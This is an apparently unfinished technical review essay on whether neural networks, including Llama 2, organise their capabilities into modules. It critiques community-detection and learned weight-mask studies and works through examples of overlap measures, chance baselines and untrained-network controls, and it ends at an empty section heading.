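Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used community detection to ask whether language models organize their abilities the way psychologists classify human ones. They studied three versions of Llama 2, each with about 7 billion weights. Each of their "modules" is a single weight matrix, and each layer has seven.

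The study began with 174 multiple-choice datasets and a list of 53 cognitive skills in four categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. GPT-3.5 labeled up to 100 questions from each dataset with the skills needed to answer them. Each dataset's count for a skill is the number of its questions that GPT-3.5 labeled with that skill.

Next they made one pruned model for each dataset. Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least, judged by an estimate of how much the model's error on that dataset would change without them. They then scored the importance of each matrix to the dataset:

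importance = (1 − |change in accuracy|) × share of the matrix's weights that remain

If accuracy changes by 10 percentage points and a matrix keeps 80 percent of its weights, its importance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

To connect skills with matrices, they multiplied each skill's count in a dataset by each matrix's importance to that dataset, then summed the products over all 174 datasets. This gave every skill a profile with one number per matrix. The similarity of two skills is the dot product of their profiles, and the similarity of two matrices is the dot product of their values across skills. To group the matrices, they ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times, recorded how often each pair landed in the same group, and clustered those frequencies.

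The groups of skills hardly matched the four categories. The ARI stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 across all three models, two pruning methods and several amounts of pruning. Two other measures of agreement were also low. The groups of matrices did differ in their mix of skills, with *p*-values below 0.05.

Finally, Bhandari and colleagues trained the models further on datasets whose skills matched a group of matrices, changing only those matrices. For comparison, they trained an equal number of randomly chosen matrices. The matched matrices changed more than the random ones but gave no significant advantage in accuracy, and training all the matrices gave the best results. They conclude that skills in these models are distributed and that the groups interact heavily, which they compare to the brains of birds and small mammals.

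### Whether the design could have found modules

The result is informative only if the method would have found cognitive modules had they existed, and there are reasons to doubt that it would have. GPT-3.5 assigned skills to the questions using its own judgment, and nobody measured those skills in the models. The list includes echoic memory (brief memory for sounds) and auditory processing speed, which a text model can't use to answer a written question. If GPT-3.5 tends to name two skills together, they will have similar profiles regardless of the models' weights.

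The importance formula is also hard to interpret. If pruning leaves 80 percent of a matrix's weights for each of two datasets, but accuracy changes by 5 points on one and falls by 40 on the other, the importances are 0.76 and 0.48. The dataset with the larger accuracy loss gets the lower score, whereas in a lesion study that loss would be evidence that the missing weights mattered. The formula also doesn't account for which weights remain, so two datasets could depend on different halves of a matrix and get the same score.

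One figure caption describes the links as normalized, but none of the equations normalizes them, so a skill that GPT-3.5 names frequently tends to get larger numbers in its profile. Here is an invented example with two matrices.

| Skill | Matrix 1 | Matrix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 80 | 60 |
| Planning | 8 | 6 |
| Comprehension | 60 | 80 |

Reasoning and planning use the matrices in exactly the same proportions, and comprehension has the opposite preference. But the similarity between reasoning and planning is 80 × 8 + 60 × 6 = 1,000, while that between reasoning and comprehension is 80 × 60 + 60 × 80 = 9,600, because this measure grows with the size of the profiles. The cosine ignores size, and is 1 for the first pair and 0.96 for the second. The same size effect gives a heavily used matrix strong links to everything in the network of matrices.

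Louvain can undo some of this, because modularity subtracts the similarity expected between two skills given their totals. If the network includes each skill's similarity to itself, reasoning and planning are 18 above expectation and reasoning and comprehension are 200 below it, which correctly favors grouping reasoning with planning. Without those self-similarities, both pairs are above expectation, the first by about 100 and the second by about 4,760, so the two common skills dominate again. It is unclear from the equations which version the researchers clustered.

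Their other evidence for communities lacks this safeguard. They interpret gaps between the eigenvalues of the network of matrices as a sign of well-defined groups, but when all the similarities are positive, one eigenvalue tends to be far larger than the rest even without such groups. In the example with three skills, the largest eigenvalue accounts for 98 percent of the total.

Bhandari and colleagues compared pruned models with randomly pruned ones and found different patterns of missing weights, which shows that the choice of dataset or the pruning method had some effect. They also repeated Louvain 100 times, which guards against its randomness. But they describe no null model for the communities. They tested for differences between clusters of pruned models using the data that had formed the clusters, and compared the skills of matrix groups they had built from those same skills. *Post-clustering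 difference testing* (2022) warns that differences found this way may be artefacts of the clustering. A fairer test would shuffle each skill's counts among the 174 datasets, rebuild the network and see whether equally distinct groups appear.

The training experiment avoids this circularity, but its comparison is very strict. Each "random" matrix was of the same type as the matched one and only one or two layers away. If neighbouring layers have similar functions, the two sets could perform equally well even when the skill is localized to that part of the network. Comparing against matrices from distant layers would have been more informative.

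### A study that recovered its categories

Han and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with hierarchical clustering. Using the neuron overlaps between their 46 tasks, they connected each task to its five nearest neighbours and cut the average-linkage tree into four groups. Comparing these groups with their four domains (language and three kinds of reasoning) gave an ARI of 0.78. They chose four groups because they expected four domains, so the study shows that the tasks fit this division, but not whether another number of groups would fit better.

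Their controls test whether tasks in the same domain group together because they use similar words. Clustering the tasks by prompt similarity gave an ARI of 0.04 to 0.39, depending on the measure. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning.

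To test significance, Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels among the tasks. This is better than shuffling columns because it preserves the overlap matrix, including any general factor. But it treats the tasks as interchangeable, and many are closely related. The formal domain includes the same kinds of sums written in digits and in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt template. When they controlled for the similarity of whole sentences, belonging to the same domain still predicted greater overlap, but much less strongly than when they controlled for shared vocabulary (0.14 standard deviations against 0.38).

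The two studies may not contradict each other. Han and colleagues used much larger models and measured each task directly, but the size of the parts each study examined could matter just as much. Han and colleagues found that the three kinds of reasoning relied on different neurons in the same layers, and a method that records only what share of each matrix survives could miss that separation.

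## Training a weight mask for each capability

Learned masks can provide information about single weights in a large network, while random lesions provide little. Csordás and colleagues trained one mask per capability on a frozen network, so a researcher can compare the masks weight by weight.

The masks apply to weights instead of neurons because two functions can use the same neuron but different incoming and outgoing weights. In that case, the neuron does little more than carry signals for both functions.

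### From keep-probabilities to a fixed mask

Each frozen weight *w*ᵢ gets an adjustable number *l*ᵢ, called its logit, which sets the probability of keeping it:

σ(*l*ᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*ᵢ))

Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a logit of about 2.2.

The network can't run with a weight that is 90 percent present. A fractional mask would rescale the weights, and that could change what the network computes. So at each training step the method draws a sample in which every weight is either in or out. For each weight it picks two random numbers, *U*₁ and *U*₂, evenly between 0 and 1, and computes

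*s*ᵢ = σ((*l*ᵢ − log(log *U*₁ / log *U*₂)) / *τ*)

This formula is the Gumbel-sigmoid. The temperature *τ* controls how close *s*ᵢ tends to be to 0 or 1, and Csordás and colleagues always set it to 1. The mask keeps the weight if *s*ᵢ is above 0.5 and removes it otherwise. With a logit of 2.2, draws of 0.3 and 0.6 give *s*ᵢ = 0.79, so the mask keeps the weight, while draws of 0.01 and 0.7 give 0.41, so the mask removes it.

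With the logarithms in the formula, the weight is kept with probability exactly σ(*l*ᵢ). The condition *s*ᵢ > 0.5 can be rearranged to *U*₁ > *U*₂^*k*, where *k* = e^*l*ᵢ. For a given *U*₂, this has probability 1 − *U*₂^*k*. Averaging over *U*₂ gives 1 − 1/(*k* + 1), which equals σ(*l*ᵢ). At the starting logit, *k* is 9, so the probability is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

Training also needs the gradient, which is how much the loss (the network's error) would change if a logit changed slightly. A threshold blocks it, because a tiny change in *s*ᵢ almost never moves it across 0.5. The method gets around this with a straight-through estimator:

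*b*ᵢ = [1(*s*ᵢ > 0.5) − *s*ᵢ]stop + *s*ᵢ

Here 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and "stop" means that the gradient calculation treats the bracket as a constant. When *s*ᵢ is 0.79, *b*ᵢ is (1 − 0.79) + 0.79 = 1, so the network runs with the whole weight, while *b*ᵢ has the gradient of the smooth *s*ᵢ. This gradient is an approximation, but its errors don't build up from layer to layer because each path from the loss to a logit crosses only one threshold.

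The network then does the target task with the weights *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ, and training adjusts the logits to reduce

loss = task loss + *α*(*l*₁ + *l*₂ + … + *l*ₙ)

where *n* is the number of weights and *α* is the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every logit down equally hard, so a weight survives only if losing it would raise the task loss enough to push back. The researchers drew at least four masks for each batch of examples and used them on different parts of the batch, which makes the gradients less noisy.

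After training, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5 and removes the rest. Most probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, so the exact cutoff rarely matters.

### Three tests of a mask

The first test applies the mask to its own task to check whether the remaining weights are enough for that task. The second applies the mask to another task to check whether those weights are specific to the first. The third inverts the mask, removing the weights it kept and restoring all the others, to check whether the network can do without them. The table shows the expected results in four idealised cases.

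| How A and B use the weights | Mask for A, tested on A | Mask for A, tested on B | Inverted mask, tested on A | Inverted mask, tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | Works | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The same weights | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Some essential weights in common | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Separate weights, with a spare set for A | Works | Fails | Works | Works |

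Inverting the mask for capability A is a clear test of whether capability B is independent only if the two use entirely separate weights. If they share even a few essential weights, B fails too, and the test doesn't measure how many they share.

The second test can be misleading if the tasks often have the same answer. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained masks for ten ways of editing a string of symbols. On the task of swapping the first and last symbols, the mask for plain copying scored 0.64 for matching the full model's output, where 1 is a perfect match. At the positions where copying and swapping require different symbols, it scored 0.01. The safest approach is to score a mask on another task only where the correct answers differ.

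### Addition and multiplication

In the first experiment by Csordás and colleagues, a network had to add or multiply two two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The researchers tested a feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, and an LSTM, which processes its input in steps and carries a memory between them. These are the accuracies in percent.

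| Weights kept | Feedforward, addition | Feedforward, multiplication | LSTM, addition | LSTM, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition mask | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| All except the addition mask | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication mask | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| All except the multiplication mask | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Each mask is enough for its own operation and nearly useless for the other, but the results for the inverted masks show that the specialisation is not clean. In the LSTM, removing either operation's weights ruins both operations. In the feedforward network, multiplication keeps 69 percent accuracy without the addition weights, but addition keeps only 20 percent without the multiplication weights. The multiplication mask is much bigger, so removing it probably takes out more of the weights that addition needs.

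When the feedforward network had only its addition weights and was instructed to multiply, it gave the sum 99 percent of the time. The LSTM gave the sum in 21 percent of cases, and in 75 percent its answer was neither the sum nor the product. Csordás and colleagues take this to mean that the two operations are more intertwined in the LSTM than in the feedforward network.

The researchers suggest that the weights the two masks share, mostly in the first and last layers, may help select which operation to perform.

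### The same operation twice

The second experiment used two separate additions to test whether a network reuses its weights when it performs the same operation in two places. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time, with the other pair set to zero, because it couldn't send both through the same weights at once. One LSTM received both pairs together and could in principle process them in turn, while another had to take them one after the other. Random guessing would be correct 1 percent of the time.

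| Weights kept | Feedforward, pair 1 | Feedforward, pair 2 | LSTM, pair 1 | LSTM, pair 2 | LSTM in turn, pair 1 | LSTM in turn, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 mask | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except pair 1 mask | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| Pair 2 mask | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except pair 2 mask | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 | 99 | 3 |

The LSTM results are close to a perfect double dissociation between two copies of the same operation, and the masks had few weights in common. A method that was bad at finding shared weights could produce the same pattern, so the researchers tested theirs on a case where they knew the weights should be shared. They copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the layers in between. The masks for the two pairs then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

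Each pair has its own inputs and outputs, so removing one pair's weights also cuts its connections to them. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers inverted the masks only in the hidden layers and used a mask trained on both additions for the input and output layers. With pair 1's hidden weights removed, the feedforward network scored 7 percent on pair 1 and 62 percent on pair 2, and the first LSTM scored 16 percent and 97 percent. The separation therefore extends into the hidden layers, although it is less clean in the feedforward network.

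They then repeated the test without masking the input and output layers. This time the network scored around 90 percent on both additions, including the one whose hidden weights they had just removed. The weights that the masks had discarded therefore included another way to add that pair. The researchers suggest that the network contains a collection of subnetworks, each able to do the task fairly well, but they don't know why it behaves this way.

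This matches the last row of the table of idealised cases. A mask finds *a* set of weights that is enough for a task, and there may be others. An inverted mask therefore tests whether a capability can survive on whatever the experimenter left in place, and the answer here depended on weights in layers that nobody was studying. (What the double-addition result implies about function is a separate question.)

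### Learning a series of similar tasks

The researchers ran a more demanding test of reuse on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. For each new task, they scrambled the pixels in a different fixed order. A network that can already classify one scrambled version needs only a new first layer to unscramble the next, because the later layers can stay the same.

They trained one network on 11 scrambled versions in turn. They trained the weights and the mask together, unlike in the other experiments. After each task they froze the weights in its mask and reset the unused ones to random values. They reset the whole first layer each time, so that a lack of free weights there couldn't prevent reuse later.

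In the later layers, the share of a new task's weights that came from earlier tasks stayed below 20 percent as long as enough unused weights remained. If the network had reused these layers, the share would have been nearly 100 percent. It rose only when a layer filled up, beginning with the output layer, which was the smallest. This increase is weak evidence of useful sharing, because a new mask can hardly avoid old weights when few others are left.

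Sharing in the later layers rose substantially when the keep-probability started at about 0.88 for the previous task's weights and 0.27 for new ones. But this required the researchers to know in advance which weights would be worth reusing.

### New combinations and harder problems

SCAN is a set of artificial commands that a network translates into moves, such as "jump twice" into two jumps. Networks often fail on new combinations of commands they know. This may be because the training examples never showed the network that "jump" works like "walk", or because the network memorised patterns without learning a general rule for "twice".

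To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues trained the network on every kind of combination, so that it had seen all the evidence. They then froze its weights and trained a mask on a restricted set, for example one in which "jump" appeared only by itself but "twice" still appeared with other commands. If the network had one rule for "twice", the mask would have to keep it, and the rule would still work for "jump twice".

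Accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply in both an LSTM and a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights leading to the "jump" move. The researchers conclude that the network used particular weights for particular combinations.

One weakness of this argument is that the penalty favours keeping as few weights as possible for the restricted set. Producing one jump in response to "jump" is easy, so training may have kept a small set of weights that is enough for that and dropped a more general route that the intact network also uses. The result shows that the restricted set doesn't require the general route, but not that the network lacks one.

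In the SCAN experiments, the network represented each word as a list of numbers, and long lists could carry the same information in many interchangeable ways. No single weight was then important enough to keep a high probability, so the final cutoff removed the whole layer after the word lists. The researchers solved this by shortening the lists to 16 numbers. An empty layer in a mask may therefore result from redundancy, even if the capability needs that layer.

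A third set of problems came from school mathematics: adding and subtracting, solving linear equations, differentiating, sorting numbers and collecting the terms of polynomials. The researchers trained a separate transformer on each type of problem at all levels of difficulty, then trained masks on the easy problems only. Accuracy on the hard problems fell for every type, even though the same rules apply to easy and hard problems. The size of the fall is difficult to interpret because the hard sets contain some easy problems.

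### Removing one class of images

For image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues instead left out one capability at a time. They trained one mask on all of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then ten more, each without the images of one class. Weights that the first mask keeps but one of these removes should be those needed only for the missing class. The researchers kept the output layer as it was in the first mask so that the network could still predict all ten classes.

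Accuracy collapsed on the absent class but hardly changed on the others. A confusion matrix, which lists how often the network gives each answer for each true class, shows which classes the network assigned the misclassified images to. The table gives the changes in percentage points for five classes, in a small network and in the 110-layer ResNet-110.

| Absent class | Small network, accuracy lost | Answers that gained most | ResNet-110, accuracy lost | Answers that gained most |
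|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63 | Bird 24, ship 19 | 91 | Bird 40, ship 21 |
| Automobile | 48 | Truck 36 | 96 | Truck 84 |
| Cat | 64 | Dog 36 | 83 | Dog 52 |
| Dog | 63 | Cat 43 | 88 | Cat 63 |
| Deer | 67 | Bird 19, horse 19 | 90 | Bird 23, dog 22, horse 21 |

When a class loses its own weights, the remaining weights may respond to features it shares with other classes. Cars and trucks both have wheels, and airplanes, birds and ships often have a blue background. This explanation seems plausible, but it is inferred from the errors, and a proper test would use airplanes on other backgrounds. The pattern of errors was similar in both networks, which suggests that it comes mostly from the images rather than the network design.

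The size of the losses is less reliable than their direction. When no airplanes are present, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so mask training favours removing weights that push the network toward that answer, even if other classes make some use of them. Some weights that look exclusive to airplanes may therefore have been removed because they interfered with the other nine classes.

The small network was trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random. In a version trained without dropout, the losses were roughly 30 to 40 percent smaller, so dropout seems to make a network more dependent on class-specific weights.

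### What an overlap of 0.3 means

Two measures of overlap, intersection over union (IoU) and intersection over minimum (IoMin), are easy to compute but hard to interpret without reference points, because nobody knows how much overlap to expect. Csordás and colleagues therefore avoided relying on overlap alone where they could.

One is chance. Ecologists use IoU, under the name Jaccard coefficient, to compare the places where two species live. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove that if two masks keep shares *p* and *q* of the weights independently, then

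expected IoU = *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

The numerator is the share of weights that both masks keep, and the denominator is the share that at least one keeps. The corresponding value for IoMin is approximately the larger of *p* and *q*.

| Share of weights kept | Chance IoU | Chance IoMin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10% and 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1% and 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 38% and 10% | 0.09 | 0.38 |

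An IoU of 0.30 is therefore slightly below chance for two masks that keep half the weights, and sixty times chance for two that keep 1 percent. Chung and colleagues recommend subtracting the expected value. They also give the standard error for *N* weights, which is approximately

√[*q*₁*q*₂(1 − *q*₂) / (*N*(*q*₁ + *q*₂)³)]

where *q*₁ = *pq* is the share that both masks keep and *q*₂ = *p* + *q* − 2*pq* is the share that exactly one keeps. For two 10 percent masks over a million weights it is about 0.0005. An IoU of 0.055 instead of 0.053 would then be highly significant and completely unimportant, so the size of the excess matters far more than its *p*-value.

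The formula also assumes that a mask is equally likely to keep any weight. This is rarely true across layers, so chance levels need to be calculated layer by layer. Suppose two masks each keep a random half of a layer with 10,000 weights and a random 1 percent of a layer with 90,000. Each mask keeps 5.9 percent of the weights overall, so the formula gives a chance IoU of 0.03. The actual expected IoU is 0.27, because most of the kept weights are in the small layer, where random masks overlap a lot.

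The maximum matters too. If one mask is *k* times as large as the other, IoU can't be higher than 1/*k*, which is where the limit of 0.26 for addition and multiplication comes from (*k* = 3.8). More generally,

IoU = IoMin / (1 + *k* − IoMin)

so if half of the addition weights were also multiplication weights, IoU would be only 0.5 / 4.3 = 0.12. IoMin is the better measure of whether one capability's weights lie inside another's, but a very large mask contains much of any other mask by accident, as the last row of the table shows.

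The final reference point is how closely two masks trained for the same task agree. Csordás and colleagues trained ten image networks and picked ten pairs of classes for each. They then trained two masks for every pair, changing only the random choices in mask training. The average IoU was 0.93. This ceiling on agreement is reassuringly high, but it could be lower in networks with more spare subnetworks, because two runs might select different ones.

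### How the penalty changes the overlap

A mask keeps weights that its task doesn't need if the penalty *α* is too weak, and loses weights that the task needs if *α* is too strong. Both errors change the overlap.

In a hypothetical network of 100,000 weights, two capabilities each need 1,000 weights and share 300 of them, so their true IoU is 300 / 1,700 ≈ 0.18. In this example, a weak penalty leaves a random portion of the unneeded weights in each mask, and a very strong penalty removes a random half of the needed weights.

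| Penalty | Contents of each mask | Size of each mask | IoU | Chance IoU | IoMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Needed weights and 50% of the rest | 50,500 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Weak | Needed weights and 10% of the rest | 10,900 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Slightly weak | Needed weights and 1% of the rest | 1,990 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Right | Needed weights only | 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
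| Too strong | Half of the needed weights | 500 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.15 |

Csordás and colleagues warn that a weak penalty can make modules seem to share more than they do, as in the first row. In the next two rows, modules seem to share less than they do, because the leftover weights enlarge the masks but rarely coincide, so they add little to the overlap. In a real network the leftover weights may not be random, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. Reporting the overlap at several penalty strengths is much safer than reporting it at one.

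They choose the penalty *α* using a mask trained on the network's full task. They raise *α* until performance starts to drop, then lower it until the masked network regains most of its original score, for example 95 percent. The same penalty worked well for networks of different sizes, and the results didn't depend much on its exact value.

The proportion of shared weights also depended on the size of the network. A feedforward network with hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 neurons could already add and multiply, but the proportion continued to change as the researchers made the layers larger, up to 4,000 neurons. Networks that are too small for their task tend to share more weights. We can therefore infer little about addition and multiplication in general from the overlap in a network of one size.

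Another option is to fix the size of the mask instead of the penalty. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) gives each weight a score and keeps a set percentage with the highest scores. Every mask then has the same size, so the chance level is known and IoU can reach 1, but the mask for a simple capability has to include weights that the capability doesn't need. The paper also notes that masks can find working subnetworks even in random, untrained networks, though its own masks did substantially better on trained ones.

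### Specialisation without reuse

Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks use different weights for different functions but rarely reuse the same weights when a function occurs twice. In their conference slides, they say that modules "tend to resist sharing".

Their explanation is that, to reuse one adder for both pairs of numbers, the network would have to convert the pairs to the same internal format and then route each result to a different place, using only ordinary weights. A transformer could in principle use one multiplier for *a* × *b* and *c* × *d* in the same layer, but not for both steps of *a* × *b* × *c*, because the second step needs the result of the first and so happens in a later layer, which has its own weights.

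This 2020 finding concerned small networks, most of them trained for one narrow task. Later studies support some of it and complicate the rest.

In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks to calculate *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) from the same inputs, with a separate output for each. They removed weights one at a time to measure their importance, then kept the most important quarter for each calculation. Early layers contained many weights that several calculations used, and later layers were more specialised. This fits the idea that calculations share weights near the inputs or outputs they have in common.

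| Tasks | Inputs | Outputs | Where the sets of weights overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and multiplication | Same | Same | Mostly in the first and last layers |
| Two additions | Separate | Separate | Little in any layer |
| Five calculations | Same | Separate | Mostly in the early layers |

Shi and colleagues also penalised weights while training the network itself, which changes the network as well as the mask. They scored how concentrated each weight's importance was on a single calculation. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one, while the first layer remained much less specialised. How modular a network looks therefore depends partly on its training. The researchers could also connect the separate pieces by hand to reproduce a combined calculation without retraining. This shows that the pieces can be reused, but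 not that the network reuses them.

Mondorf and colleagues used a string-editing model with 58 million weights and masked the outputs of its neurons instead of the weights. Most pairs of masks had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. This may not be far above chance for the larger masks, since the largest kept 39 percent of the neurons' outputs and two random masks of that size would have an IoU of 0.24. The masks for three operations that rearrange a string (reversing it, swapping its ends and shifting it) overlapped more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 and an IoMin of about 0.60.

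The copying mask was the smallest, and the other masks contained most of it. The mask for repeating a string could also copy one with 90 percent accuracy, but the copying mask couldn't repeat. This looks more like reuse than anything in the double-addition experiment. However, the masks for the three rearranging operations overlapped heavily but were worse at each other's tasks than many pairs with less overlap, so the amount of overlap was a poor guide to what a mask could do. The masks also changed noticeably when the researchers replaced missing outputs with zeros instead of averages.

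Sharing seems more extensive in some larger language models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the parts and connections that models use for different judging tasks, such as rating reviews. It reports a dense common core, mainly in the middle and late layers, in every model it classes as modular. In a model with 12 billion weights, the overlap between different tasks was no higher than the overlap between two halves of the data for one task, which is the right ceiling. But judging tasks resemble each other in what they ask and how the model answers, so this overlap could come from a shared function, a shared format or both.

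## Checking that a learned mask reveals the original network

A mask that lets a network add numbers doesn't prove that the intact network used the same weights to add. Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training. It uses examples and gradients to adjust the network until the answers are right, but it switches weights off instead of changing their values. This may create a function that the intact network never used.

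### Masks over untrained networks

Training a mask can create an ability that the original network never learned. This is clearest in a network with random, untrained weights. It has no learned modules, so anything a masked version can do must come from the choice of mask.

Suppose a task needs a connection of strength 0.70 between an input and an output, and the network has five random paths between them, with strengths of −0.62, 0.41, 0.34, −0.05 and 0.88. A mask that keeps only the second, third and fourth paths gives 0.41 + 0.34 − 0.05 = 0.70. Five paths offer 32 combinations and twenty offer about a million, so masking a fairly large random network can approximate almost any connection.

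*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of research to 2019, when Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can match the whole network's performance after training on their own. Soon afterwards, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues proposed that some subnetworks work before their weights are trained, and introduced a method for finding them. Other researchers then proved that these subnetworks exist in large enough networks, and later proofs greatly reduced the size required.

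Christopherson and colleagues found that such subnetworks can perform well. They took a small untrained network and trained only a mask, using 5,000 images of clothing in ten categories. With 81 percent of its weights removed, the network classified 82.7 percent of new images correctly, while random masks scored about 9 percent. In a related experiment, training the remaining weights as well raised accuracy only from 82.5 to 83.4 percent.

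They also trained masks for several medical imaging tasks over one frozen random network. The masks for detecting breast cancer in ultrasound images and for classifying skin lesions overlapped well above chance, and the breast cancer mask overlapped less with the mask for diagnosing retinal disease. They summarize this as "similar tasks, similar masks". The network had never learned any of these tasks, so the overlap can't come from a module that training created. Mask training probably picks the same random weights for two tasks when the same combinations of pixels are useful for both.

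The evidence for this is slight. Christopherson and colleagues call the experiment speculative, and they judged the similarity of the tasks by intuition. Someone else might have predicted the opposite result, because breast ultrasounds and retinal scans are both grey cross-sections, whereas skin lesions appear in colour photographs. But if the finding holds up, masks for related capabilities will overlap more than expected by chance even in a network without modules, so the overlap between masks learned over an untrained copy of the network would be a better baseline than chance.

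### Separating the two conditions of a rule

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether a network that has learned a rule with two conditions handles each condition separately. In each problem, the network was given four images and had to find the one that broke the rule. Under one rule, for example, one shape had to be inside another and touching it. Other rules involved the number of shapes. The language version used four sentences, and the conditions were whether two words, such as the subject and the verb, were singular or plural.

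They trained three copies of each network for each rule. The networks were two versions of ResNet50, which classifies images, and BERT-Small, a language model with four layers. They left out a vision transformer because it never learned the rules. They then trained masks for each condition and tested them on two sets of problems. For the "inside" mask, the odd image in the target test had shapes that touched, but neither was inside the other. In the other test, the odd image had one shape inside the other without touching it.

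If the network handles the conditions separately, keeping only the mask's weights should make it do better on the target test than on the other test, and removing them should make it do worse. A network that has only memorised what a correct image looks like should do equally well on both. The table shows how often the difference between the two tests was statistically significant.

| Comparison | Keeping only the mask's weights | Removing the mask's weights |
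|---|---|---|
| Trained networks against no difference | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Trained networks against untrained ones | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The second row leaves out the wider ResNet. Keeping only the mask's weights always gave the expected result in trained networks, but it usually did in untrained networks too, so this test is weak evidence of what a network has learned. Removing the weights is more informative, but three networks per rule are very few for this kind of significance test. One of the seven results in the last cell, the one for verb number, probably comes from the untrained networks, which tended to show a difference in the wrong direction, while the trained networks showed no reliable difference.

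In two of the three networks for the rule about number and contact, the contact masks kept 31 to 42 percent of the weights available to them, while the number masks kept less than 3 percent. Lepori and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 handles contact in a small, separate subnetwork and number more diffusely, but these counts don't support calling the contact subnetwork small.

### What the untrained control rules out

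The control shows that mask training with the settings used doesn't produce the expected removal results from just any weights, though other settings might. For each trained network and condition, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings. Among those whose masks did their own task well, they chose the one that gave the largest difference in the expected direction after removal. They then used the chosen settings on the untrained networks, without choosing settings for them separately.

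Masks over random weights can be very sensitive to their settings, so an untrained control may fail only because its settings were poor. When Christopherson and colleagues used Ramanujan's method on the clothing images, accuracy ranged from 18.6 to 84.4 percent, depending largely on how many weights each layer could keep.

After removal, the untrained image networks scored at chance on both tests. But an untrained network presumably can't find the odd image before removal either, so the result would be the same whether or not the mask had found anything separate.

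Finally, mask training has more useful features to work with in a trained network than in an untrained one. The trained network may have learned to detect outlines and gaps, and mask training could combine these features into an "inside" detector that the network didn't have. A closer control would be a network trained on similar images with a different rule, such as one that had learned only about number and contact. If an "inside" mask trained over that network passed the same tests, passing them would not be evidence that the first network had a separate mechanism for "inside".

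### Several masks can do the same job

Even if a mask reflects the intact network, another mask might do so equally well. Lepori and colleagues trained three masks per condition with the same settings and compared them in one ResNet50 trained on the rule about inside and number. Within each condition, they divided the number of weights shared by all three masks by the number in at least one. Between conditions, they took the weights shared by all three masks for each condition and computed the IoU of the two sets.

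| Comparison | Ten earlier layers | Last two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Three masks for "inside" | 0.96–0.98 | 0.99 |
| Three masks for number | 0.13–0.37 | 0.41–0.52 |
| "Inside" against number | 0.03–0.12 | 0.24–0.32 |

In every layer, the overlap between conditions was lower than the overlap within either condition, which supports the view that the conditions use different weights. But using only the weights common to all runs makes the overlap between conditions look smaller. Suppose an "inside" mask and a number mask each keep 1,000 weights and share 200, so their IoU is 200 / 1,800 = 0.11. If only a random 300 of the number mask's weights appear in all three runs, they will include about 60 of the shared weights, and the IoU falls to 60 / 1,240 = 0.05. Comparing individual masks both within and between conditions would be fairer.

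The three number masks may differ because the network has several ways to count shapes, or because each mask kept different weights that it didn't need. A simple test is to run the network with only the weights that all three masks kept. If the network can still count shapes, the other weights were unnecessary, but if it can't, the masks probably depend on different weights.

Getting identical masks from several training runs shows that the search is repeatable, but other masks may work about as well. Mondorf and colleagues trained five masks for one string-editing operation with different random seeds, and all five were identical. However, their method doesn't sample masks randomly, so the seeds changed little besides the order of the training examples. The masks did depend on the replacement values and on the strength of the penalty. For repeating a string, a mask that kept 32 percent of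 the outputs matched the full model almost as well as one that kept 65 percent (0.98 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match).

Another test of the method used small transformers compiled from written programs, where the neurons each program uses are known exactly. The masks recovered all of these neurons. This is a valuable check, but a compiled program normally has only one way to compute its result, so it doesn't test what the method does when a network has several.

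### Inferring a distribution over masks

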